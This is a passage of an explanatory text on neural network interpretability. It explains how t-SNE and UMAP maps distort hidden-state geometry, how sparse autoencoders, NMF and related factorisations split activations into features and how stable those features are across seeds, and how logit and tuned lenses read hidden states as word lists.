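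the sum over all pairs of p(i,j) × log(p(i,j)/q(i,j)).

The sum grows quickly when true neighbours are placed far apart on the map, but only slightly when distant states are placed close together. The procedure finds a local minimum, so a different random seed can give a different layout.

McInnes, Healy and Melville introduced UMAP in 2018. It links each state to its k nearest neighbours and gives each link a weight of exp(−(d − r)/s), where d is the distance to the neighbour, r the distance to the nearest neighbour of all, and s a width fitted to each state. The nearest neighbour therefore always has a weight of 1, however far away it is. After combining the two weights for each pair into a single w, UMAP minimises

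the sum over all pairs of −w log v − (1 − w) log(1 − v),

where v is a similarity that falls from 1 towards 0 as two points move apart on the map. The part with w pulls neighbours together and the part with 1 − w pushes other points away.

In both methods, using few neighbours tends to break the map into fragments, while using many brings out broader groups. UMAP also has a minimum distance setting, which controls how tightly points can pack and so how compact the clusters look. Changing the random seed can rotate or mirror a map and rearrange its groups, which makes two maps hard to compare. *Comparing Deep Neural Nets with UMAP Tour* (2021) addresses this by aligning the data from different layers or networks before displaying them.

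### Why clear clusters can mislead

*Clustering with t-SNE, provably* (Linderman and Steinerberger, 2017) proves that t-SNE recovers well-separated clusters when the data contains them. However, a reader who sees clear clusters on a map cannot conclude that the data has them too, because *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) shows that the same map can come from data with strong clusters and from data with almost none.

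They measured separation with the silhouette score, which compares a point's average distance to its own cluster with its average distance to the nearest other cluster. A score of 1 means perfect separation and 0 means none. They proved that for any score between 0 and 1, t-SNE can turn some dataset with that score into a map with a score of 1.

The proof uses the fact that adding a constant to every squared distance doesn't change the probabilities. Suppose a state has only two neighbours, at squared distances 1 and 4, and σ is 1. The formula gives them probabilities of 82 and 18 per cent. If the squared distances are 101 and 104 instead, the extra factor cancels and the probabilities stay the same, even though the second neighbour is now only 1.5 per cent farther away than the first, rather than twice as far.

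Hidden states may often be closer to the second case, since distances between points in high-dimensional data tend to be nearly equal. Noise adds a similar amount to all the squared distances, so ignoring the constant can help t-SNE reveal a weak but real grouping, although the map doesn't show how weak the grouping is.

Nearly equal distances also make the map unstable. Bergam and colleagues took 200 equidistant points, changed the squared distances by at most 1 per cent and obtained very different maps. In another test, they sampled 400 points from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions and added a single point at the overall average. The clusters disappeared from the t-SNE map, while the PCA plot barely changed. In so many dimensions, most points were closer to the central point than to the other points in their own cluster, so the central point became the nearest neighbour of almost every point.

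The effect also appeared when the researchers mapped 2,225 BBC news articles, using vectors of 1,024 numbers from the language model RoBERTa. Adding 220 points designed to disrupt the map halved its silhouette score for the five news topics. Adding 1,100 distant outliers did not damage the clusters, because t-SNE placed the outliers among the other points. The researchers also proved that no t-SNE map can show an extreme outlier, however far away it is in the data. A language model token with very large activations may therefore lie far from all the others in the data but appear among them on the map.

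UMAP reacted less strongly to a single added point but was also unstable when distances were nearly equal. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) mentions that UMAP also fails to preserve the global layout and spreads points roughly evenly even when their true density varies. The weights partly explain the even spread, since every state has a neighbour with a weight of 1, whether the region is dense or sparse.

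| On the map | PCA | t-SNE and UMAP |
|---|---|---|
| Two points lie close together | They may differ on an axis that is not shown | They are probably neighbours, but this needs checking |
| One cluster is larger than another | It varies more along the axes shown | Not informative |
| Two clusters lie far apart | The true distance is at least as large | Not informative |
| A region is densely packed | Points may overlap only in this view | Not informative |
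| No outliers are visible | They may lie along another axis | Not informative |

The entry for distance between clusters under PCA holds because leaving out axes can shorten a distance but never lengthen it. On the first axis of the toy matrix, "bank" and "river" are 1.2 apart, while their true distance is 2.2.

### Drawing successive states as a path

Connecting the points for successive hidden states gives a path, as in Elman's PCA plots. Garcia, Munz and Weiskopf built an interactive version for recurrent networks in *Visual analytics tool for the interpretation of hidden states* (2021). One of their examples is a 100-unit LSTM that classifies film reviews as positive or negative with 85 per cent accuracy.

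The tool collects the hidden state after every word of 100 reviews and plots them all on one t-SNE map. It colours each point by the prediction the network would make if the review ended there, from pink for negative to blue for positive. The user then picks a review, and the tool draws its path and labels the words that caused large changes. In a typical positive review, the path starts in a neutral region and soon jumps to the blue side, with large steps at "wonderfully" and "fascinating".

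One path jumped to the positive side at the name of the actress Kristy Swanson, although the sentence had contained no praise up to that point. This suggests that the network had learned to associate her name with good reviews, which the final prediction alone would not have revealed. The colours come from the network's own output layer, so this evidence doesn't depend on the map.

The lengths of the lines are less reliable. The tool's bar chart of the true distances between successive states shows that, in the same review, a line that suggested a large jump represented a smaller change than another line did. Garcia and colleagues therefore use the true distances, not the map, to decide which words to label.

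PCA paths can also mislead because random movement produces smooth curves. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) proved this in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* for a point that takes random steps in a space with many more dimensions than steps. After t of n steps, the point's position along PCA axis k follows cos(πkt/n), and that axis accounts for 6/(π²k²) of the variance. The first axis accounts for 61 per cent and the second for 15 per cent, even though the walk has no preferred direction.

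Plotting the first two axes against each other gives a parabola, since cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1. A reader could easily mistake the bend for a turning point in the computation. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein studied how a network's weights change during training, but the mathematics applies to any such path and may well apply to the residual stream. With 32 layers and 4,096 coordinates, the plot would show a smooth curve even if each layer's addition were unrelated to the others.

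Some researchers have looked for evidence outside the curve. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) treats a trend in such a plot as meaningful only because the model's error on unfamiliar inputs followed the same trend. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) explains that the artefact can be recognised because each axis oscillates at its own frequency and the slowest oscillation holds the most variance. The paper's plot, from a network trained on nuclear physics, also separated even from odd numbers of protons, which noise alone should not produce.

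### Activation atlases

Points on a map show which states are similar, but not what they have in common. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter and colleagues (2019) replaced the points with synthesised images. They ran a million photographs through Inception V1 and recorded the hidden state at one random position in each. They then used UMAP to place the states on a flat map and divided the map into a grid. For each cell, they averaged the states and synthesised an image that would produce a state similar to the average.

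The resulting atlas shows animal heads in one area, then fur, legs, sandy ground and water, with each area blending into the next. Each cell has a label for the class that its average state supports most. In a middle layer, the cells that contributed most to "fireboat" showed windows, cranes and water. The windows supported "streetcar" even more strongly, so the water had to help distinguish the two. The atlas also suggested why adding a baseball to a photograph could change the network's answer from "grey whale" to "great white shark", which led to a test on real images.

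An atlas can only include states that occur in the sampled photographs, and it combines the distortions of UMAP with those of feature visualisation. Averaging the states in a cell can also produce a misleading image. In the toy matrix, the average of "loan" and "lake" is (2, 1, 1, 3), which is the row for "bank". If a faulty map put "loan" and "lake" in the same cell, the image would show a mixture that neither word contains. Carter and colleagues also traced paths across the atlas, for instance from water through beach to cliffs, but they drew these afterwards on the flat map, and they note that the corresponding route through the full space is unknown.

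### When the shape is the finding

In some studies, the shape on the map is itself the finding. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found the circles of weekdays and months using a sparse autoencoder. They grouped similar directions from the autoencoder, rebuilt the hidden states from one group at a time and plotted them with PCA. The circles were clearest on the second and third axes, because the first measured intensity.

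To find out whether models use the circles, the researchers gave them problems such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B solved 31 of 49 and Llama 3 8B solved 29. GPT-2 solved only 8, about as many as expected from guessing, although it has a circle too. In the two larger models, the researchers then moved the state for the starting day to another day's position on the circle and replaced the part of the state outside the circle's plane with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire state. The circle therefore contains nearly all the information about the starting day that these models use.

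In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B adds days and months as ordinary numbers, rather than by moving around the circle. Asked for the month six months after August, it computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. When the researchers copied part of the hidden state from this question into an ordinary addition problem, the model tended to answer 14. The model had combined the two numbers by layer 18, but a circle for the answer appeared reliably only from layers 22 to 25.

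The curve between the days may not mean anything either. Engels and colleagues found that "very early" and "very late" moved a weekday towards its neighbours, as if the circle represented continuous time. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, found that distances along such curves match differences in the model's output. But Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found that when they moved a state around the circle in equal steps at layer 2 of Llama 3.1 8B, the output hardly changed near each weekday and changed rapidly in between. It changed smoothly only when they intervened at layer 28, close to the output.

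Gupta and colleagues also found that the time of day moved a weekday's state by at most 6.3 degrees, while adjacent days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases like "very rainy" had a similarly small effect. In sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the state halfway to the next day changed the predicted time by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it the same distance in a direction outside the circle changed the prediction by one to two hours. This is strong evidence that the gaps between weekdays do not encode time of day. But weekdays are separate categories, so the result may not carry over to a continuous quantity such as colour.

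The number of characters in a line is closer to a continuous quantity. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. They averaged the layer 2 hidden states for each character count from 1 to 150, then applied PCA to the 150 averages. Six axes captured 95 per cent of the variance, and the averages formed a helix-like curve. The 95 per cent applies only to the averages, which leave out nearly all the other variation between individual states.

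A smooth series of averages can produce waves under PCA with no special mechanism behind them, so the helix alone would be weak evidence of one. Gurnee and colleagues attribute its ripples to packing many distinguishable values into a few dimensions, and a simulation of points that attract near neighbours and repel the rest also produced ripples. Interventions gave stronger evidence. Removing the six dimensions seriously harmed predictions only where the next token was a line break. Within those dimensions, replacing the average state for the true count with the average for another count changed whether the model started a new line. Some attention heads also rotate the curve to line up with a similar curve for the line's width, which lets them detect that the end of the line is near.

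The model stores the character count along a curve rather than a single line. A linear probe still predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, so its score alone would not have revealed the curve.

### Checking a map before trusting it

Running t-SNE or UMAP with several seeds and several settings for the number of neighbours shows which groups depend on the starting layout. There is little reason to trust a group that appears in only one run. But agreement between runs cannot rule out the exaggeration that Bergam and colleagues describe. Their weakly and strongly clustered datasets have the same t-SNE solutions, so both would look equally convincing with any seed.

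Shuffling each column of the activation matrix separately gives a baseline, because it keeps the values of every unit but removes the way the units vary together. If the shuffled data produce equally clear clusters, or a first PCA axis with as much variance, the original map is not evidence of shared structure. If the map shows a path, shuffling is too easy a test because it also removes the smoothness that any gradual process would have, so a random walk with the same number of steps is a fairer comparison.

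The most direct way to check a map is to measure distances in the full space. For example, Gupta and colleagues computed the shortest closed route through the average states of the seven days of the week, without projecting them, and it followed the calendar. There are 360 possible closed routes, so this is unlikely to be a coincidence. For larger maps, a common measure is trustworthiness, which falls below 1 when neighbours on the map are not neighbours in the full space. In *The Shape of Addition*, it was 0.991 for t-SNE and 0.995 for UMAP. However, trustworthiness uses only the ranking of neighbours, and Bergam and colleagues' weakly clustered data have the same ranking as the original data. To check whether a gap between clusters is real, researchers therefore need to use the distances themselves, for example by computing the silhouette score in the full space as well as on the map.

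## How can a hidden state be split into meaningful parts?

Factorisation describes each hidden state as a weighted sum of shared directions, which gives a list of parts and the amount of each. It can therefore show that a state, such as the one for "bank", contains two patterns at once. A flat map cannot show this because it gives each state a single position. Researchers in interpretability, explainable AI and topic modelling all use factorisation.

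### One problem, several constraints

Suppose we want to describe the rows of the activation matrix A with k directions. We put the directions into the columns of a matrix V, the dictionary, and the weights into a matrix U, which has one row for each state. The product UVᵀ is then an approximation of A, and the task is to

minimise ‖A − UVᵀ‖²,

which means squaring every entry of the difference and making the total as small as possible.

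On its own, this problem has infinitely many equally good solutions. In the toy matrix, "loan" is twice the money direction (2, 1, 0, 0), and "bank" is the money direction plus the water direction (0, 0, 1, 3). We could replace the money direction with the row for "bank", (2, 1, 1, 3), and still fit the matrix perfectly. But "loan" would then be twice the new direction minus twice the water direction, so its description would involve water.

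We have to constrain U or V to get a usable answer, and the choice of constraint determines the method. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) showed in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* that the main methods for finding concepts in image networks all solve this problem under different constraints.

| Constraint | Method | Description of a state |
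|---|---|---|
| Each row of U has a single 1 and otherwise zeros | k-means | A member of one group |
| The columns of V have length 1 and are at right angles | PCA or SVD | A mixture of all directions, with positive and negative weights |
| U and V contain no negative numbers | Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) | A sum of parts |
| A neural network computes U, and most of U is zero | Sparse autoencoder (SAE) | A sum of a few parts from a large dictionary |

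Singular value decomposition (SVD) is the calculation behind PCA. When the activation matrix is not centred first, SVD finds directions from the origin instead of from the average state.

### K-means, SVD and NMF on the toy matrix

K-means alternates between assigning each row to the nearest group centre and moving each centre to the average of its rows. With two groups, "bank" must go into one of them. The total squared error is 15 if "bank" joins "loan" and "debt", and 12.5 if it joins "river" and "lake". K-means does not always find the grouping with the lower error, because the result depends on the starting centres. If they are "debt" and "lake", "bank" joins the money words and stays there. The better grouping represents "bank", "river" and "lake" by their average, (0.67, 0.33, 1.33, 4), which makes "river" look related to money. A third group does not help, because the best solution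 splits off "lake" and leaves "bank" with "river".

SVD reproduces the toy matrix exactly with two directions. Their singular values, which measure how much of the matrix each direction accounts for, are about 7.8 and 5.3. The squares of these values add up to 90, the sum of the squares of all the entries in the matrix. The directions are roughly

(0.20, 0.10, 0.31, 0.93) and (0.87, 0.44, −0.07, −0.21).

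The first SVD direction has to fit all the rows as well as possible, including "bank", so it mixes water with some money. The second direction must be at right angles to the first, whose entries are all positive, so it needs at least one negative entry. SVD therefore describes "river" as 3.1 times the first direction minus 0.7 times the second, and the subtraction removes the money that the first direction added.

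NMF does not allow subtraction. It recovers the money and water directions, apart from their order and scale, and writes "bank" as their sum.

| Token | K-means group | SVD weights | NMF weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| loan | 1 | 1.0 and 4.4 | 2 and 0 |
| debt | 1 | 0.5 and 2.2 | 1 and 0 |
| bank | 2 | 3.6 and 1.5 | 1 and 1 |
| river | 2 | 3.1 and −0.7 | 0 and 1 |
| lake | 2 | 6.2 and −1.4 | 0 and 2 |

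SVD and NMF both fit this matrix with zero error, so we can't choose between them by fit. We prefer NMF's answer because we know how the matrix was made. Nobody knows how a real layer's states are made, so preferring NMF there means assuming that the network builds them by adding parts.

### How NMF finds its factors

The usual algorithm starts with random positive numbers in U and V and improves them in turn. Saini and Papalexakis (2020), in *Analyzing Representations inside Convolutional Neural Networks*, apply it to activation matrices. Without their additional terms, the rule is

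U (new) = U × (AV) / (UVᵀV)

V (new) = V × (AᵀU) / (VUᵀU),

where the multiplication by the fraction and the division work entry by entry. The top of the fraction measures how strongly a direction matches the real data, and the bottom measures how strongly it matches the current reconstruction. If the reconstruction contains too little of a direction, the fraction is above 1 and the weight grows.

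For example, the weights for "bank" might start at 0.5 for money and 2 for water, with the correct directions already in V. The dot products of "bank" with the two directions are 5 and 10, and those of the reconstruction are 2.5 and 20. The fractions are 5/2.5 = 2 and 10/20 = 0.5, and multiplying the starting weights by them gives new weights of 1 and 1. This takes a single step because the directions are correct and at right angles. Normally V changes as well, and the algorithm needs many rounds.

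Multiplying positive numbers never gives a negative one, so the constraint holds automatically. But a weight that reaches zero stays at zero, and different starting numbers can lead to different results.

Saini and Papalexakis jointly factorised the activations of several layers of an image classifier and the pixels of its input images, using the same image weights throughout. Each factor therefore links a set of images to a set of units in every layer and an average pattern of pixels. The factors' groups of units overlapped less in deeper layers.

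### Sparse autoencoders

To allow for superposition, an SAE uses a dictionary larger than the hidden state, typically 2 to 16 times as large in the recommendations Barez and colleagues collect. With so many directions, almost any state has countless exact descriptions, and the SAE is trained to find one that uses only a few directions.

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns a hidden state h into a list of weights z, and the decoder turns the weights back into an approximation ĥ:

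z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec.

Each entry of z belongs to one feature and works like a unit in an ordinary layer. The columns of W_dec are the directions in the dictionary, so z is a row of U and W_dec is V, with the constant b_dec added. Training adjusts all four sets of numbers to reduce

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (the sum of the entries of z).

The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction and the second penalises large weights, which pushes many of them to zero. The second term uses the size of the weights because gradient descent can't minimise the more direct measure, the number of non-zero weights, which doesn't change when a non-zero weight changes slightly. The SAE could also halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving every weight and doubling the length of every direction. To prevent this, researchers usually fix the length of each direction at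 1.

The penalty also makes the weights too small. If a state consists of one direction at strength 1, the SAE minimises (1 − z)² + λz, where z is the weight, which gives z = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the weight is 0.9 instead of 1. TopK SAEs avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest weights. JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each feature and set any weight below it to zero.

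Older dictionary methods search for the best weights separately for each state. An SAE's encoder computes the weights in one pass, which makes the method practical for billions of tokens, but these weights may not be the best ones. Barez and colleagues also describe features that never activate, which can make up 10 to 50 per cent of the dictionary in a poorly tuned SAE, and features that fail to activate on some inputs they should cover. For instance, a feature for words that start with S may not activate on "short" because a feature for "short" already includes part of its direction. A reader who saw only examples that activate the first feature would not notice the missing cases.

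### From numbers to a display

Each column of U contains one value per token, so a factor can colour a text just as a single unit can. Alammar shows this in Ecco with ten NMF factors from the first MLP of a language model processing a passage from *Notes from Underground*. Each factor has a small line graph along the side, and pointing at a graph colours the tokens by that factor's weight. One factor responds to pronouns. Others respond to the beginning, middle or end of the passage, which suggests that they track position instead of meaning.

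The picture depends on how negative activations are handled and on the random seed, but shows neither. The code in Ecco's *NMF* documentation page sets all negative activations to zero, because NMF cannot handle them. This loses little inside GPT-2's MLPs, where negative values are small, but would discard much more in the residual stream. Semi-NMF avoids the problem by allowing negative numbers in V but not in U. The code also fixes the random seed, so rerunning it produces the same factors and cannot reveal whether a different start would have changed them.

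An SAE usually has too many features to draw side by side, so online platforms such as Neuronpedia let users look up features from published SAEs. The usual display lists the texts that activate a feature most and adds a short label, often written by a language model. The label may come with a score for how well it separates texts that activate the feature from texts that do not. For image models, the display shows the parts of images that activate a feature most. These displays treat a feature just as earlier methods treat a unit, so they have the same weaknesses as other top-example lists. They also do not show how much a feature affects the output, because a network may represent the grass in a photograph of a dog without using it to recognise the dog.

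### Which factorisation works best?

Fel and colleagues compared PCA, k-means and NMF on the second-to-last layer of three image classifiers, using ten classes from ImageNet. The results for ResNet50 were:

| Method | Relative error | Share of weights that are zero | Instability | Distance from real states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| NMF | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
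| k-means | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.29 |

Lower is better for every measure except the share of zeros. To measure instability, the researchers ran each method on different subsets of the images, matched the resulting directions as closely as possible and measured how much they differed. The last column gives the distance from a reconstructed state to the nearest real one.

PCA has the lowest error, as expected, because a theorem guarantees that no other method with the same number of directions can do better. The theorem does not guarantee that the directions are meaningful. If every photograph in a class shows a dog's head, for example, the head causes little variation and PCA may miss it. PCA can also reconstruct negative values in a layer where a ReLU has removed them.

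NMF is not the best of the three methods on any of these measures, but its error is close to PCA's and its instability is less than half of PCA's. The methods ranked in the same order for error and instability in the other two networks. Fel and colleagues therefore recommend NMF as a compromise. That seems reasonable here, where each analysis covers one class and all the activations are positive or zero. These results are weaker evidence about language models, whose residual streams contain negative values and cover every subject at once.

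Researchers have since moved to larger dictionaries and added SAEs to the comparison. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) compared the methods on several large vision models. For the image model DINOv2, a TopK SAE accounted for 89.5 per cent of the variance and semi-NMF for 67.4 per cent. Semi-NMF was more stable, scoring 0.93 against the SAE's 0.54. The study measured stability as the average cosine similarity between matched directions from different runs, so a score of 1 means the directions were identical.

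The evidence is less complete for language models. Barez and colleagues report that semi-NMF has matched SAEs in small tests, but that few researchers have compared them systematically at scale. Recent work found that independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for statistically independent signals, can perform about as well as SAEs, although earlier studies had dismissed it. Older dictionary methods sometimes find better dictionaries than SAEs but are much slower. SAEs are therefore popular partly because they scale easily, and not only because of the quality of their features.

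### Different seeds, different features

An SAE's weights start as random numbers, so researchers can train two SAEs from different starting values on the same data and compare the results. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, did this for an MLP in Pythia 160M, a small language model. Both SAEs had about 33,000 features and read the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. An algorithm paired each feature of one SAE with a feature of the other to maximise the total similarity. The researchers counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder vectors and matching by decoder vectors gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

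Only 42 per cent of the features were shared between SAEs, and only 30 per cent for an SAE with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B. Even with nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features in any one had no counterpart in the other eight. Agreement decreased with dictionary size and increased with training time.

A good label did not guarantee that a feature would reappear. The number after each label in these examples is its score, where 1 is perfect:

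| Feature in one SAE | Its partner in the other SAE | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Adverbs of frequency, such as "often" (0.94) | Adverbs of frequency, such as "frequently" (0.99) | 0.97 |
| Percent symbols after numbers (0.95) | Percentage symbols (0.97) | 0.75 |
| Abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations (0.865) | A few characters inside a longer word (0.56) | 0.10 |

Paulo and Belrose chose the last pair because it had one good label and one poor one, so it is not typical. On average, shared features had better labels. But the pair shows that someone who trained only the other SAE might never learn that the model distinguishes country names in court citations. They conclude that an SAE divides up the space in a useful way but does not give a complete list of the features the model uses.

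A larger experiment suggests that the disagreement matters less than these percentages imply. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 and estimated how often each feature reappears. About 52 per cent of the features were stable, reappearing in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and about 10 per cent were unstable, reappearing in at most 5 per cent. These figures are not directly comparable with those of Paulo and Belrose, because Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder vectors and let several features share a partner.

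Removing stable features from the reconstruction harmed it and the model's predictions much more than removing unstable ones. The researchers removed four times as many unstable features because those activate less often. The labels for unstable features also tended to describe spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9 per cent of them, compared with 11.3 per cent of the labels for stable features.

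Individual unstable features did not reappear, but the region of space they covered did. An artificial dataset shows how this can happen. It contained 100 known features in 32 dimensions, and 20 of those features lay in the same plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly with every seed, but the features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The SAEs found the plane on each run but divided it up differently.

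Curved features may cause the same problem. The weekday circles also lie in a plane. Paulo and Belrose suggest that SAEs trained with different seeds could represent such a shape using different sets of straight directions. This would explain some of the instability, but Gerasimov and colleagues note that they have not shown that every unstable feature arises this way.

Stability also depends on the type of SAE. With a similar number of active features, 0.3 per cent of features were unstable in SAEs that used the original penalty, compared with 9.8 per cent in TopK SAEs. However, the TopK SAEs explained 89 per cent of the variance, and the others explained 83 per cent. More training did not remove the instability, because the unstable share levelled off at about 8 per cent after 10 billion tokens. When the researchers trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing,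 most of the stable features disappeared, yet many features still received labels with high scores.

### When the data allow more than one answer

Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement between seeds to the many local optima of the SAE's training objective, a problem that a better training procedure might fix. The data may also fit several dictionaries equally well, in which case better training might not be enough. A set of concepts is identifiable if unlimited data would determine it uniquely, apart from trivial changes such as renaming the concepts.

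*A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) gives an example with two concepts and two hidden states, u and v. A researcher observes each state half of the time, and two explanations fit this observation.

| Explanation | Concept | How often it occurs | State it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 3/4 | u with probability 2/3, v with probability 1/3 |
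| 1 | b | 1/4 | always v |
| 2 | c | 1/2 | always u |
| 2 | d | 1/2 | always v |

Under the first explanation, u occurs with probability 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2, and v with probability 3/4 × 1/3 + 1/4 = 1/2. The second explanation gives the same probabilities directly. But the meaning of v differs, because a state of v is equally likely to come from a or b under the first explanation and certainly comes from d under the second. More data cannot show which explanation is right, because both predict the same data.

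NMF can have a similar ambiguity. Suppose we had only two tokens, with the rows (4, 2, 1, 3) and (2, 1, 2, 6). We could explain them with the money and water directions, using weights of 2 and 1 for the first token and 1 and 2 for the second. Or we could use the two rows themselves as directions, with a single weight of 1 for each token. Both solutions are exact and contain no negative numbers. The original toy matrix avoids this ambiguity because it contains pure examples of each pattern, such as "loan" and "river". Barez and colleagues mention a general result that guarantees a unique NMF solution if every factor has a sufficiently pure example. In a real layer, we usually can't confirm that such examples exist.

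Any guarantee therefore needs assumptions about the concepts or about how they produce hidden states. For a broad class of models, Squires and Ravikumar prove a theorem that treats these two kinds of assumption separately. Each kind allows certain changes to the concepts, and the data cannot rule out a change that both allow. If the only such changes are renamings, the concepts are identifiable.

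Suppose a hidden state is a linear mixture of independent concepts whose values all follow the same bell curve. Rotating the concepts leaves their joint distribution unchanged, and adjusting the mixture to match leaves the states unchanged too, so no dataset could determine which directions correspond to the original concepts. This is why independent component analysis (ICA) depends on concepts whose values do not follow bell curves.

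SAEs assume that few concepts are active at a time. According to *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), older dictionary methods that make this assumption often recover the same dictionary, in theory and in practice. The theory requires that no two directions be too similar or too close to opposite. An SAE whose weights cannot be negative needs separate features for a direction and its exact opposite, so representing both would break this condition. Barez and colleagues add that strong similarities between directions are probably unavoidable in large language models, whose concepts are closely related.

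### Making the dictionary more stable

*Archetypal SAE* tries to restore stability by restricting the directions, which an ordinary SAE can place anywhere. Here, every direction must be a weighted average of real hidden states, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. For the toy matrix, (2, 1, 0, 0) would be allowed because it is the row for "debt", but SVD's second direction would not, because it contains negative numbers and no average of the rows does.

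Averaging over hundreds of millions of states would take too much computation, so Fel, Lubana and colleagues first reduce them to 32,000 group centres with k-means. A relaxed version lets each direction move slightly away from the averages. On DINOv2, this version had a stability of 0.93 and explained 89.3 per cent of the variance, compared with 0.54 and 89.5 per cent for the TopK SAE.

Stable directions are not necessarily correct. A method that put "bank" in the river group on every run would be stable but miss half of what the state contains. Fel, Lubana and colleagues therefore also tested whether the features match known objects. They made collages of four objects, such as different gems, passed them through image models and checked whether each object had a feature that could detect it. On DINOv2, the archetypal SAE reached an average accuracy of 95 per cent and the TopK SAE 81 per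 cent. This is good evidence for the constraint, although real images rarely consist of separate objects with one correct label each.

Part of the gain in stability may come from starting the directions at the k-means centres, as the published pseudocode does, instead of at random vectors. If runs use the same centres, they start with the same dictionary and have less opportunity to diverge. Comparing them with ordinary SAEs that also start from those centres would show how much the constraint itself contributes.

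*Beyond SAEs* (2026) changes how the weights are computed instead of changing the directions. It proposes that an encoder's imperfect weights push the dictionary in inconsistent directions during training. Like older methods, its method, ConSDL, therefore solves for each state's weights separately before every dictionary update. In both vision and language models, the resulting dictionaries agreed more closely across seeds than those of existing SAEs.

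Gerasimov and colleagues found a way to keep the ordinary encoder. They pooled the features from several training runs, removed duplicates and used the features that reappeared most often to initialise a new SAE. After brief training, it explained nearly as much variance as a normal SAE and had far fewer unstable features. However, the method requires training several SAEs to obtain one, and it is likely to leave out a feature found in only one run, even if that feature corresponds to something real in the model.

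## How can a language model's hidden state be read as a list of words?

The directions in a dictionary have no labels, so someone has to work out their meaning from examples. Hidden states in a language model can be read more directly, because the model already contains a matrix, the unembedding, that turns vectors into words. The unembedding normally receives only the final state of the residual stream, but earlier states have the same number of coordinates, so a lens can pass them through it too, usually after some adjustment. This produces a ranked list of words for any layer and position.

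The main lenses all use the formula

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(M h)),

where h is a hidden state and M is a matrix that translates it into the coordinates of the final layer. The model's own final normalisation, norm, rescales the result to a standard size, and the unembedding W_U gives every word a score. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing by the total. (The "words" are really tokens, so some are only fragments.)

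| Lens | Choice of M | Where M comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | The identity, which leaves h unchanged | Nothing to fit |
| Tuned lens | A learned matrix, plus a learned constant | Training to match the model's final prediction |
| Jacobian lens | An average derivative | Measuring how later states respond to small changes in h |

To see why M matters, suppose a model has only two words and two coordinates. Its final layer stores money in the first coordinate and water in the second, but an earlier layer stores them the other way round. In that earlier layer, the state (0, 3) stands for money. If we leave out the normalisation and use the identity for M, the scores for "money" and "water" are 0 and 3, so the lens gives "water" a probability of 95 per cent. If M instead swaps the coordinates, the lens gives "money" a probability of 95 per cent.

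### The logit lens

The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, shows what the model would output if the remaining layers added nothing. It can work because layers only add to the residual stream, so the coordinates often keep roughly the same meaning from one layer to the next. For example, when GPT-2 is given "We train GPT-3, an aut", the lens shows "oreceptor" as the continuation at some layers and "oregressive" at later ones.

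The logit lens works less well on other models. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that for BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top word in more than half the layers was often the token the model had received as input. The lens also favours certain words whatever the text. To measure this bias, the researchers averaged the lens's probabilities over many texts and compared them with the average of the model's final probabilities. In most layers of GPT-Neo 2.7B, the two averages differed by about 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, the final outputs of two Pythia models of very different sizes differed from each other by only 0.0068 bits. A word may therefore rise through the list from layer to layer because this bias is fading, and not because of anything in the text.

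Belrose and colleagues give two reasons for these failures. Later layers may add a vector whose average is far from zero, and the model may depend on that constant. The coordinates also drift, so the same direction can mean different things in distant layers.

### The tuned lens

The tuned lens corrects for both problems by replacing h with M h + b, where the matrix M handles the drift and the vector b stands in for the missing constant. Each layer has its own M and b, which start as the identity and zero, so training begins with the logit lens. The model's weights stay fixed. If p is the model's final probability for a word and q is the lens's probability, training reduces the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

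the sum over all words of p × log(p/q).

For example, if the model gives "money" and "water" 50 per cent each and the lens gives them 25 and 75 per cent, the divergence is about 0.21 bits. It is zero only when the two distributions match. The target is the model's own prediction, even when it is wrong, so nobody has to label the data.

In tests by Belrose and colleagues, the tuned lens was much less biased than the logit lens and predicted text better on every family of models. A lens trained for LLaMA 13B also worked well on Vicuna 13B, a chat model built from LLaMA. The directions that most influenced the lens also tended to influence the model's output, so the lens was relying at least partly on information that the model uses.

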